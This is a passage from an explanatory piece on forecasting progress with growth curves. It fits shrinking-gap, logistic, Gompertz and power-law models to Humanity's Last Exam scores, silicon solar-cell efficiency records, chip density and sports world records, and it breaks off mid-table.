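| Constant fraction per unit of effort, effort doubles every 10 years, until 10% is left | 41 | 2053 |
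| Speed doubles every 10 years | 30 | 2042 |
| Speed doubles every 5 years | 16 | 2028 |

One answer thus gives dates from 2028 to 2866, and it provides no reason to prefer any row. Of the nine researchers whose views on the pace Hanson recorded, four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down. The question also didn't specify a unit for "distance". A researcher who took it to mean the work still to be done could reasonably expect constant speed under steady effort, but one who took it to mean performance on tasks had no reason to expect that.

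A larger survey in 2016 asked a similar question, and AI Impacts extrapolated its 107 usable answers in the same way. The median extrapolation was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Experience seems to explain part of the difference. Answers from people with less than 10 years in their subfield implied 24 years, compared with 86 for those with at least 10 and 142 for the eight with at least 20.

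AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that newcomers may overrate it. The first explanation can't easily account for the whole spread. If speed doubles every 10 years in the example above, someone who extrapolates from the last 20 years gets 180 years and someone who extrapolates from the last 5 gets 115. That difference is much smaller than the one between 142 and 24. Faster acceleration would widen the difference, and the figure of 142 is very uncertain because it comes from only eight veterans.

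### Building the frontier series

The frontier series is the best result achieved up to each date. To build it, a forecaster sorts all results by date and keeps each one that beats every earlier result. Most mistakes come from choosing which results to include.

The results should come from the same questions under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports that Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems. In February 2026, Epoch AI also significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs code, so differences between scores from before and after the upgrade may reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

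A record score is also partly luck. On a test of about 2,150 questions, a model whose true score is 50% typically scores about one point above or below that. The highest score among five equally good models is on average about 1.2 points too high. This bias grows as more laboratories enter, which makes progress look slightly faster than it is.

If the last record is a year old, a fit to the record dates alone leaves out a year in which nobody improved on it. One simple check is to add the standing record at the current date as an extra observation and see whether the rate constant drops.

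### Two ways to fit

With the target L fixed, the quickest fit is a straight line through the logarithm of the gap. Write y = ln(L − P) for each record P at time t, with t̄ and ȳ for the averages. The estimate of the rate constant is

k = −Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Nonlinear least squares works with the scores themselves. A computer searches for the k and the starting gap D that minimise

Σ(P − L + D·e^(−kt))²

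The two methods weight records differently. An error of δ points in the score changes the logarithm of the gap by about δ/(L − P), so a two-point error matters little when the gap is 80 points but a great deal when it is 5. The latest records can therefore dominate a log regression when chance affects them most. Log regression also cannot be used if a record equals or exceeds L, because the logarithm is undefined. Nonlinear least squares gives a two-point error the same weight at any score, which is closer to how test scores behave.

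Nonlinear least squares can estimate L as well, but this adds a third parameter. With log regression, values of L should be compared by their errors in points, not by how straight the lines look, because each value produces a different set of y values to fit.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 13.4% on the text-only questions, which leave out the 14% that need a picture. By September 2026 the highest published score was 61.4%.

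Over those 20 months, the gap from 100% fell from 86.6 to 38.6 points. The rate constant is ln(86.6/38.6)/20, or 0.040 per month, and the half-life is 17.2 months. If faulty questions limit scores to 80%, the gap from 80% fell from 66.6 to 18.6 points and the half-life is 10.9 months. The shorter half-life doesn't make the forecast more optimistic, because that curve levels off at 80%.

Two more records fall between these dates. Live Science reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports 53.3% for Claude Fable 5 in June. A month later Claude Opus 5 scored 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. That tied with Fable 5, so it isn't included in the frontier series. Each half-life in the table is calculated over the time since the previous record.

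| Month | Record (%) | Gap from 100 | Half-life (months) | Gap from 80 | Half-life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 13.4 | 86.6 | | 66.6 | |
| February 2026 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 17.4 | 31.6 | 12.1 |
| June 2026 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 26.7 | 16.5 |
| September 2026 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 18.6 | 5.8 |

If the log of the gap fell in a straight line, each column of half-lives would be constant. Neither column is, but chance could explain much of the unevenness, and four records are too few to show whether the line is straight. A score near 50% on about 2,150 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. With that margin on both scores and a ceiling of 100, the half-life could be anywhere from 17 to 71 months between February and June, and from 8 to 17 months between June and September. A constant half-life of about 17 months would fit both ranges, but only at their edges.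 The real margins are probably narrower, because the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

A bigger problem is that different people ran the tests. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) is a leaderboard on which one organisation tests every model in the same way. Its scores include 13.37%, with a margin of 1.44 points, and its highest in March 2026 was 37.72%, more than 10 points below the record Live Science had reported a month earlier. The leaderboard may not have included the strongest systems. Using only this leaderboard's scores gives a half-life of up to 29 months instead of 17, or less if the top score was already some months old. Choosing between a uniform series and a complete one therefore affects the result more here than choosing a fitting method.

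Spending wasn't constant either. The Decoder reports that one run of the exam cost about $2,200 for Fable 5, the most of any model that the testing company Artificial Analysis had tried.

The starting score is lower than it would be on an ordinary exam, because the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Scale AI reports over 70,000 submissions. The models failed on 13,000 of these, which then went to human reviewers. Those models were bound to score badly on the remaining questions, and a new model with different weaknesses could gain a few points without being better overall. At launch the best score was 8.3%, from OpenAI's o1. Starting from 8.3% instead of 13.4% shortens the half-life in this fit only from 17 to 16 months, but it would have a large effect on a forecast made in the first few months.

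### How little the data say about the limit

The table shows fits to all four records under different limits. The typical miss is the root-mean-square difference between the curve and the records. Both the typical miss and the forecasts come from nonlinear least squares.

| Limit (%) | Half-life, log regression (months) | Half-life, nonlinear (months) | Typical miss (points) | Forecast for September 2027 (%) | Forecast for September 2028 (%) |
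|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 65 | 68 |
| 80 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 70 | 75 |
| 90 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 73 | 80 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 17.9 | 1.2 | 75 | 84 |

The two fitting methods agree to within a month. Raising the limit from 70 to 100 doubles the half-life, but the typical error stays below 2 points in every row, about what chance alone could produce. When the limit is also fitted, nonlinear least squares puts it at about 110%, an impossible exam score. The records so far show little curvature, so they provide almost no information about where the curve will end.

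The rate is also uncertain. With the limit fixed at 100, the usual 95% interval for the slope of the log regression corresponds to a half-life between 14 and 25 months. That calculation assumes that the four misses are independent and the model is correct, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A forecaster in February 2026 would have had only the first two records, and a curve with any limit above 48.4% could be fitted exactly to them. Limits of 60, 80 and 100 would have given half-lives of 6.5, 12.1 and 17.4 months, and forecasts for September 2026 of 54.5%, 58.8% and 61.0%. The result of 61.4% rules out a limit of 60 but doesn't distinguish between 80 and 100, because their forecasts differ by about the margin of error of a single score. Live Science reports that the exam's organisers thought at launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Reaching 50% by then from a start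 of 8.3% would have required a half-life of about 12.6 months, but the record was still just short of 50% in February 2026.

Evidence about the limit has to come from the questions themselves. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the text-only answers in chemistry and biology could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding. Those subjects make up about 18% of the exam, so the limit would be about 95% if all the other answers were correct, and about 70% if every subject had the same error rate. A limit between 90% and 95% seems a reasonable central guess, assuming that wrong answer keys are rarer in mathematics, the largest subject, where reviewers can check an answer by working it out. Auditing a random sample of a few hundred questions would narrow the range more than another year of scores.

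Mistaking the experts' 90% for a limit would also change the forecast by years. The fitted curve passes 90% in the second half of 2029 if the limit is 100%, but with a limit of 90%, it doesn't come within one percentage point of 90% until late 2032.

Later scores may not settle the question, because the exam is changing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists Humanity's Last Exam among its "legacy" evaluations and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, in its main index. The highest published score on HLE-Diamond is 80.2%. Adding that score to the old series would make the gap from 100% appear to halve almost at once, from 38.6 to 19.8 points. HLE-Diamond scores belong in a new series with its own ceiling, and the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 can be checked only if someone keeps running new models on the original 2,500 questions.

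## Other growth shapes and what they predict

The forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam all assumed a shrinking gap. With a ceiling of 100%, the shrinking-gap curve through the first and last records (13.4% and 61.4%) reaches 76% in September 2027. A logistic curve through the same two records reaches 87%, and most of that 11-point difference comes from the choice of formula. The two records in between slightly favor the shrinking gap, which misses neither by more than about 3 points, while the logistic misses the February 2026 record by 7. But two records from different testers are weak evidence.

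### Curves without a ceiling

Linear growth adds the same amount every year:

P(t) = P0 + vt

Here v is the yearly gain. In this formula, the speed of progress doesn't depend on how much has been achieved or how much remains. On a scale with a ceiling L, progress reaches the ceiling after (L − P0)/v years, without slowing down beforehand.

Exponential growth follows P(t) = P0·e^(gt). It assumes that progress makes further progress faster, as when revenue from one generation of chips pays for a bigger effort on the next. The doubling time is 0.693/g at every level of performance.

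In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises in proportion to performance, so dP/dt = aP². The solution is

P(t) = P0·T/(T − t), with T = 1/(aP0)

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and performance becomes infinite at some time T. The same happens when doubling times shrink more slowly. If the first doubling takes d years and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, where q is below 1, all the doublings together take d/(1 − q) years. With d = 1 and q = 0.9, the total is 10 years. The first three doublings take about 2.7 years, compared with 3 under exponential growth, so a short record looks almost exponential. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the useful part of such a forecast is the date by which the growth must have changed shape.

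### Curves with a ceiling

The logistic curve combines exponential growth with a brake:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/L)

P(t) = L/(1 + A·e^(−rt)), with A = (L − P0)/P0

The factor 1 − P/L, the share of the range still unfilled, slows growth as P approaches L. The equation suits a product that spreads by word of mouth, because each owner can persuade others but fewer and fewer people remain to be persuaded. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, looks for something that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill, but he also accepts a good fit to a large part of the curve as evidence of logistic growth.

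A benchmark score doesn't multiply, so using a logistic curve for it needs a different justification. One possibility is that ability rises at a constant rate and the score is a logistic function of ability. The score is then also a logistic function of time.

The Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in 1825 to describe human mortality, is also S-shaped:

P(t) = L·e^(−B·e^(−ct)), with B = ln(L/P0)

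The Gompertz curve assumes that the percentage growth rate falls by a constant fraction each year. Taking logarithms gives ln(L/P) = B·e^(−ct), so the gap between the current level P and the limit L shrinks exponentially on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that the distance to a limit, measured in orders of magnitude, halves every two years is therefore a Gompertz curve.

In the remaining formula, the gap falls as a power of time:

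L − P(t) = (L − P0)·(1 + t/τ)^(−b)

Steady effort can produce this curve when some faults are harder to fix than others, because the easy ones get fixed first. The constant τ sets how much time had already passed when the record starts. Each halving of the gap takes longer than the last, so this curve predicts later dates than all the others.

### Seven forecasts from two scores

Suppose the best score on a test is 20 in year 0 and 40 in year 1, and the ceiling is 100. Every formula in the table passes through both scores. The power law uses τ = 1.

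| Shape | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Years until 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law gap | 49 | 55 | 62 | 70 | 149 |
| Shrinking gap | 55 | 66 | 81 | 95 | 7.2 |
| Gompertz | 59 | 74 | 91 | 99 | 4.8 |
| Logistic | 64 | 83 | 97 | over 99.9 | 3.7 |
| Linear | 60 | 80 | 120 | 220 | 3.5 |
| Exponential growth | 80 | 160 | 640 | 20,480 | 2.2 |
| Hyperbolic | infinite | | | | 1.6 |

Depending on the curve, the predicted time to reach a score of 90 ranges from under two years to about 150 years. Linear growth must fail by year 4, exponential growth by year 2.3 and hyperbolic growth by year 1.6, because these curves pass 100, the maximum score. For a quantity with no maximum, such as a chip's operations per second, passing 100 would not rule out a curve.

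One more score, from year 2, would help a lot in telling some of these curves apart. The power law predicts a gain of 9 points in the second year, the shrinking gap 15 and the logistic 24, so a test with an error of 2 points could separate them. The same test couldn't separate the Gompertz curve from a straight line until year 3, because their forecasts differ by less than a point in year 2 and by 6 points in year 3.

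The power-law forecast depends heavily on τ, which sets when the process began. With τ = 0.1 the forecast for year 5 is 50, and with τ = 10 it is 76. As τ grows, the curve approaches that of the exponentially shrinking gap, because a few more years add proportionally little to the age of an old process. A forecaster who fits a power law to time should therefore state when the process began and justify that choice.

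### Plots that show the shape

Each formula becomes a straight line on a suitable plot.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Straight for | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | t | Linear growth | v |
| ln P | t | Exponential growth | g |
| 1/P | t | Hyperbolic growth | −1/(P0·T) |
| ln(L − P) | t | Shrinking gap | −k |
| ln(P/(L − P)) | t | Logistic | r |
| ln(ln(L/P)) | t | Gompertz | −c |
| ln(L − P) | ln(1 + t/τ) | Power-law gap | −b |

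The logistic row uses the log-odds of the score, with L in place of 100%. If the data bend on one plot, the direction of the bend suggests which plot to try next. A log gap that steepens over time points towards a logistic or Gompertz curve, and one that flattens, towards a power law.

The last four plots need a value for L, and a wrong value causes the same bends. For example, yearly scores of 50, 70, 80 and 85 follow a shrinking gap with a limit L of 90 and a half-life of one year. If L is set to 100, the gaps are 50, 30, 20 and 15, and the fraction left after each year rises from 60% to 67% to 75%, as it would under a power law. If L is set to 86, the gaps are 36, 16, 6 and 1, and the fraction left drops from 44% to 38% to 17%, which looks like the start of a logistic. A forecaster who doesn't know L can't identify the growth shape from these plots alone.

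Good fits can also mislead when the ceiling isn't in dispute. Meade and Islam simulated data from known growth processes in 1998, and concluded that measures of fit are an inadequate guide to which process produced the data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, quote this warning and argue that forecasters should have heeded it. ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-shaped curve.)

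### The two ends of a logistic

Rewriting the logistic equation for the gap G = L − P gives

dG/dt = −r(P/L)G

Logistic growth follows the shrinking-gap equation with a rate constant of rP/L instead of k, where P is the score and L is the ceiling. The rate therefore rises with the score and approaches r near the ceiling. In the example, r is 0.98 per year, and the rates measured over the first five years are 0.29, 0.51, 0.73, 0.87 and 0.93. The delayed exponential that Evans and colleagues found in practice data behaves similarly.

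The shrinking-gap and logistic models make almost identical predictions near the ceiling. If both start at a score of 90 with a rate of 0.98 per year, the shrinking gap gives 96.3 after one year and the logistic gives 96.0. After two years they give 98.6 and 98.5. Hardly any tests are precise enough to detect such small differences. Scores from the bottom half of the scale are much more useful for telling the models apart, because growth slows from the start in the shrinking-gap model but speeds up until the midpoint in the logistic.

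Far below its ceiling, a logistic looks like exponential growth. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − P/L), so at 1% of the ceiling it still grows at 99% of r. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100 and would double every year without the ceiling. Its values in years 0 to 3 are 1, 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48. An exponential growing 95.5% a year matches the first and last values and is within about 1.5% of the other two. By year 7, the exponential reaches 109 and the logistic 56.

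*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* advises forecasters to ask where the S-shape comes from instead of looking for the best-fitting logistic. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) tested fits on points generated from different stretches of a logistic. When all the points came from before the inflection point, the fit could fail completely or give very wide error estimates. Adding more points from before the inflection point narrowed the error estimates when the fit worked but didn't make it work more often. A few points spread along the curve were more useful than many at one end.

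### Inflection points and plateaus

A logistic's speed is proportional to P(1 − P/L), where P is the current value and L is the plateau. Plotted against P, the speed is a parabola that is zero at 0 and L and highest halfway between, so the inflection point is at L/2. A forecaster who uses a logistic and says growth has just started to slow at a value of 40 is therefore also predicting a plateau of 80.

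A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, but not every S-curve does. A Gompertz curve has its inflection point at L/e, or 37% of the ceiling L, so its ceiling is 2.7 times the value there. Sandberg and colleagues replace the logistic's braking factor, 1 − P/L, with any function that falls from 1 to 0, and show that the resulting curves can match up to the inflection point and still level off at different heights. They also construct a braking factor that has no effect until P reaches half the ceiling. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below it would contain no information about the ceiling.

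Their simulated epidemics show how this could happen. A tenth of each population has a different level of immunity from the rest. In the first epidemic, about 25% of the population can catch the disease, and the incubation period is one day for everyone. In the second, 99% can catch it, but the incubation period is one day for that tenth and ten days for everyone else. The case counts are indistinguishable until about day 18 and then diverge sharply.

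Early logistic fits also tend to put the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that they tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling close to twice the current value. Modis reports that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, especially when the data are noisy. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

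That miss was within the error Modis expected. Based on simulations with Alain Debecker, he estimates an error of ±20% in the fitted ceiling, at 95% confidence, when the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%. This estimate assumes the data are logistic, so it excludes the risk of choosing the wrong shape.

Sandberg and colleagues also tried an earlier stretch, using five noisy points from before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the growth rate. These averages are weak evidence that the ceiling can be estimated from early data, because before seeing any data they treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is already 1.

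### Successive S-curves

A technology that levels off may be replaced by another with a higher ceiling. The total is then a sum of logistic waves:

P(t) = Σ Kᵢ/(1 + e^(−rᵢ(t − τᵢ)))

Wave i adds Kᵢ to performance and has its midpoint at time τᵢ. If the waves arrive at regular intervals, the long-run shape depends on their relative sizes. If each wave adds the same amount, performance grows linearly. If each multiplies performance by the same factor, it grows exponentially. If each removes the same share of the remaining gap to a final limit, the gap shrinks exponentially, in steps.

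Burg and Ausubel looked for such waves in computer chips in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (PLOS ONE, 2021). Moore's law originally described the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip. Chips have also become larger, so Burg and Ausubel used the number of transistors per square millimetre. They took the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, using early data from Fairchild Semiconductor and later data from Intel.

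Of three models of density growth, six logistic waves scored best on AICc, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The six waves scored −46, compared with −40 for two logistic waves with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and −26 for exponential growth in two phases, with doubling times of 17 and then 33 months. The exponential model's errors weren't random, since every density from 1999 on was above the fitted curve. In the six-wave model, density typically rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then barely changed for at least three.

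The evidence is good for some kind of staircase but weaker for exactly six waves. Six waves need 18 parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly values. Burg and Ausubel found starting values for the fit by searching the data for steep rises followed by flat stretches. That search made steps easier to find, and AICc doesn't penalise it. They also fitted the models to the whole record, so the scores don't measure how well any of the models would have forecast.

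A forecaster in the mid-1980s could have fitted the first of the two large waves perfectly and still badly underestimated later transistor density, because that wave levels off at about 3,000 transistors per square millimetre and the next at about 10 million. An exponential through the steps would have been far more accurate over decades, though too optimistic about the few years after each jump.

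Burg and Ausubel also fitted a logistic to the midpoints of the six waves. The fit suggests that density will level off after one or two more waves. They call this step speculative, and it rests on six estimated points. They thought the next wave was due and named demand from AI as a possible reason for companies to pay for it.

Technology jumping is the move from one wave to the next. Processor clock speeds rose from about 5 MHz in 1981 to 2 GHz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 GHz because faster switching produced more heat than chips could shed. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip, so the number of operations per second kept rising for work that programmers could divide among the cores. The fastest computers gained about 12 orders of magnitude in speed between 1965 and 2015, a doubling roughly every 1.3 years.

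Jumps like this kept growth exponential only because several things grew together. Faster chips are of little use in a computer with slow memory, and a new factory needs enough customers to pay for it. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so the market has had to grow at a similar pace. Modis calculates that the transition is smoothest when the new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. A forecaster can therefore look for a successor already in early use. Without one, past jumps are weak evidence that another will follow, because lists of exponential trends seldom include technologies that failed to jump.

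### Ceilings that nobody can locate

Forecasters disagree about whether to include a ceiling when they know one must exist but not where it is. The argument for including it is that growth always runs out of something, whether energy, money or customers. An exponential with no end date implies that the ceiling is too far away to matter. Giving even a wide range for the ceiling makes the forecaster's assumption explicit, so others can dispute it.

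*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* presents the opposing case. It agrees that "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true but calls the slogan an annoying talking point in debates about AI. Anyone can redraw a rising trend so that it flattens just below the level that worries people, but the slogan gives no reason to expect it to flatten there rather than far above.

Past attempts to locate ceilings support this objection. Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, although the amount of oil is finite. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert put the global peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, less than a tenth of the number recorded by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They warn that choosing a formula with a computable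 ceiling creates "spurious certainty" when the early data contain little information about the ceiling.

How much the ceiling matters depends on the milestone. For a logistic, the time to reach a milestone M is

T = ln(M/P0)/r + ln((L − P0)/(L − M))/r

The first term is the wait under exponential growth at rate r. The second is the wait under a shrinking gap with k = r, and it accounts for all of the delay the ceiling causes. The table gives the wait for a quantity to reach a milestone of 50 if it starts at 1 and initially doubles about once a year.

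| Ceiling | Years until 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| 500 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 8.2 |
| 51 | 11.3 |
| Below 50 | never |

A ceiling ten times the milestone delays the milestone by about two months, and a ceiling twice the milestone delays it by a year. Leaving out a distant ceiling therefore barely affects the forecast date, and fitting one only adds noise. If the ceiling could be below 60, it matters more than the growth rate.

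A forecaster who knows only the current value could guess that the ceiling is twice as high, a rule of thumb that Sandberg and colleagues discuss. The distribution behind the rule gives a quantity a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold and a 2% chance of growing fiftyfold. But Intel's chip density grew about tenfold several times in a row, and Sandberg and colleagues regularly saw ceilings far above twice the current value. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow suddenly.

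When forecasting a milestone, it is more useful to directly estimate the chance that the ceiling lies below it, based on physical limits, faulty test questions or the size of the market. If that chance is 30%, the forecast should give the milestone at most a 70% chance of ever being reached, however well an exponential fits the data so far.

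## Past technologies and records that approached a limit

Forecasters have applied the shrinking-gap model to solar cells, world records in sport and factory defects. Physicists calculated the limit for silicon solar cells from the properties of the material, and the limit for defects is zero by definition. Sports researchers had no limit known in advance, so they estimated it from the same curves they used to forecast.

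### Silicon solar cells

A solar cell's efficiency is the percentage of sunlight's power it converts into electricity. In 2002 Goetzberger, Luther and Willeke fitted a shrinking-gap curve to the record efficiencies. For silicon, 29.4% is "almost universally regarded as the limit", according to IO+'s *A Dutch-Chinese breakthrough claimed solar panels to become more rewarding than ever*.

Two records from before 2002 are enough for a forecast of the same kind. Jäger-Waldau (2020), in *Material research for photovoltaics*, reports that the first modern silicon cells, made by Bell Labs in 1954, had an efficiency of 6%. Green, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)*, list a University of New South Wales cell that reached 25.0% in March 1999. The gap to the 29.4% limit fell from 23.4 to 4.4 percentage points in 45 years, a half-life of 18.7 years.

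The table extends that curve and compares it with later records. The last record comes from the *Detailed Balance (DB) Charts*, which AMOLF, a Dutch research institute, keeps up to date.

| Date | Record (%) | Gap from 29.4 | Half-life since previous row (years) | Forecast from 1954 and 1999 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 6.0 | 23.4 | | |
| March 1999 | 25.0 | 4.4 | 18.7 | |
| 2017 | 26.7 | 2.7 | 26 | 27.2 |
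| October 2022 | 26.8 | 2.6 | 97 | 27.6 |
| January 2025 | 27.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 27.7 |
| July 2026 | 28.1 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.8 |

After 27 years the forecast is 0.3 points too low. A straight line through the 1954 and 1999 records would have reached 36.5% by now, far above the limit. A logistic curve with the same limit gives 28.6% for July 2026, which is nearly as close. For October 2022 it gives 28.4%, which is 1.6 points too high, while the shrinking-gap curve was 0.8 points too high.

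The rate was far from constant, though. Efficiency barely moved between 2017 and 2022, and then the gap halved in under four years. Some of this unevenness could be measurement error, since Green and colleagues give the 27.8% record a margin of 0.4 points, a quarter of the remaining gap. The 1999 figure also changed when the tables adopted a reference spectrum from 2008. A forecaster in 2002 would have seen 24.7% for the same cell, and starting from that figure lowers the forecast for 2026 by 0.2 points.

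Effort wasn't steady either. The 1999 cell had an area of 4 square centimetres and came from a university. The 27.8% cell is more than 30 times as large and came from LONGi, a Chinese manufacturer. Solar installations were growing exponentially over the same decades, so companies had more and more to gain from a better cell. The half-life may therefore lengthen if the industry stops growing.

Knowing the limit made the forecast much easier. In late 2022, a shrinking-gap curve fitted to the records of 1999, 2017 and 2022, with the limit estimated from those three points rather than from physics, would have put the ceiling at 26.9%. LONGi passed that in less than two years. Estimates of the practical limit have also been too low. Schuster (2020), in *Analytical framework for the assessment and modelling of multi-junction solar cells*, put the practical limit for the silicon industry at 26%,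 and by August 2024 LONGi had made a 350-square-centimetre cell with an efficiency of 27.0%.

Estimates of the physical limit have also been revised. In *Updating the Limit Efficiency of Silicon Solar Cells*, Wolf revisited an estimate from 1970 because researchers had since come to understand effects that nobody recognised then. IO+ describes a January 2025 paper which argues that 29.4% is too low for outdoor panels because the usual calculation ignores the direction of sunlight. This difference matters little for the records in the table, which laboratories measure under standard conditions, but would matter for a forecast of electricity per panel.

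Silicon is also the solar material that succeeded, and a forecaster could have picked others whose records stopped improving. The record efficiency for amorphous silicon, a cheaper form without a regular crystal structure, has been 10.2% since July 2014. Indium phosphide has stood at 24.2% since March 2013, and gallium arsenide at 29.1% since October 2018. Any shrinking-gap curve fitted to these materials in 2014 or 2018 would have predicted further gains. Companies and laboratories can stop working on a material long before it reaches its limit, and a list of examples drawn from today's leading technologies leaves such cases out.

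### How tandem cells get past 29.4%

Silicon absorbs a photon, or packet of light, only if the photon carries more than a certain energy, called the bandgap. Photons with less energy pass through, and any energy above the bandgap is lost as heat. A material with a larger bandgap loses less of the energy in blue light but lets more red light through, so a solar cell with a single absorber always loses a large part of the sun's power.

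A tandem cell puts a second absorber on top of the silicon. The top layer has a larger bandgap and absorbs the higher-energy photons, and the silicon absorbs much of the light that passes through. Schuster calculates that an ideal silicon tandem could be over 40% efficient if the top layer's bandgap is 1.70 electronvolts, but only about 30% efficient if it is 1.55. The bandgap matters this much because the layers are usually wired in series and must carry the same current, so the layer that generates less current limits the other. In Schuster's simulations of real materials, adding a common top layer with a bandgap of 1.55 electronvolts reduced the electricity a silicon cell would produce over a year.

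Engineers have since found better combinations. The top layer is usually a perovskite, a type of crystal that is easy to make as a thin film. Schuster noted in 2020 that perovskite–silicon tandems had reached 27% efficiency, passing the silicon record of 26.7%. AMOLF now lists one at 35.2%, nearly 6 percentage points above silicon's limit. An efficiency record doesn't show how long a cell lasts, and Green and colleagues label the record for perovskite cells without silicon as initial performance.

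The silicon forecast concerned cells with silicon as the only absorber, so the tandem's success doesn't contradict it. The tandem would contradict a forecast that used 29.4% as the limit for all solar cells, but a cell with five stacked junctions had already reached 38.8% in 2013. The idea of stacking absorbers dates from 1955, so a careful forecaster could have known in advance that the limit applied to only one design.

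### World records in sport

In athletics nobody can calculate the limit from physics. Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, estimated it from the records themselves. They collected 3,263 world records in 147 Olympic events between 1896 and 2007, covering track and field, swimming, cycling, speed skating and weightlifting, and fitted curves of the form

R = b + Δ·e^(−at′)

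Here R is the record, b is the limit and a is the rate. The time t′ runs from 0 at the first record of a period to 1 at the last.

Few events could be fitted with a single curve. Berthelot and colleagues started each fit with three records and added later ones one at a time. When the fit began to worsen, they ended the period and started a new curve. This gave 363 periods, or about two and a half per event, averaging 26 years each. The average rate of 3 per period corresponds to a half-life of roughly 6 years. The fits explained 91% of the variation on average, after adjustment for the number of parameters.

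One study estimated that sports records had risen from 75% of their limits in 1896 to 99% in 2007. If conditions stayed the same, records in half of the events would be within 0.05% of their limits by 2027, and in 90% of events by 2068. In the 100 metres, 0.05% is about 0.005 seconds.

The good fits are weaker evidence than they look, since a new curve begins whenever the old one stops fitting. *From Oxford to Hawaii Ecophysiological Barriers Limit Human Progression* (Desgorces, Berthelot and colleagues, 2008) fitted ten older contests in the same way, including the Oxford–Cambridge boat race and the swim across the English Channel, and explained 95% of the variation. But a forecast works only if the current curve lasts. The sample had 216 breaks in about 9,400 years of event history, or about one every 43 years per event. At that rate, more than a third of the events would start a new curve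 within 20 years, usually with a new limit.

The formula also biases the estimated limit towards the latest record. Only a and b are estimated, because Δ is fixed at the difference between the first and last records of the period. Suppose a race time falls from 130 to 125 minutes. The formula then sets the starting gap at 5 minutes, so a curve that starts at 130 has to level off at 125, the current record. The fit can shift the whole curve slightly, but it leaves little room for a limit far beyond that record. Fixing Δ in this way is partly why records appear to be at 99% of their limits.

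The forecast dates are much less certain than "by 2027" suggests. Berthelot and colleagues give the average limit a margin of 2.28% either way, about 45 times the 0.05% gap at which they count a limit as reached. Their interval for the date runs from 2002 to 2120. A cruder calculation uses their reported averages, in which the gap fell from 25% to 1% in 111 years. That is a half-life of 24 years, and at that rate the gap reaches 0.05% around 2110. The 2027 date depends on the faster rates in each event's final period, and some of those periods contain only a few records.

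Effort grew, so steady effort can't explain the curves. The Olympic Games had 240 competitors from 14 nations in 1896 and 11,100 from 202 nations in 2004. Even so, the number of new world records per event fell from 0.72 a year in 1971 to 0.17. This is good evidence that records had become harder to break, though changes in doping may have contributed to the fall. A record set with the help of drugs in the 1980s could stand for decades after testing became stricter, even while clean athletes were still improving.

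Another way to handle uneven progress is to let the rate vary from one competition to the next. *Universality, limits and predictability of gold-medal performances at the Olympic Games* (2012) does this for winning performances. If Δp is the gap between a winning performance and the limit, the relative improvement in year y is

ξ = (Δp(y−4) − Δp(y))/Δp(y−4)

ξ is the fraction of the gap that closed since the previous Games. It can be negative, because a champion can be slower than the last one. The paper treats ξ as normally distributed and estimates its mean, its spread and the limit for each event. If the mean were 0.1, the gap would have a half-life of about 26 years. The model gives a probability that a record will be broken at the next Games, which is easier to check than a date for the end of progress. The limit for each event is still an estimate from past results.

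### Later records

The marathon is the clearest miss for forecasts of this kind. The table uses milestones from Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026).

| Year | Men's record | Average gain since previous row (seconds per year) |
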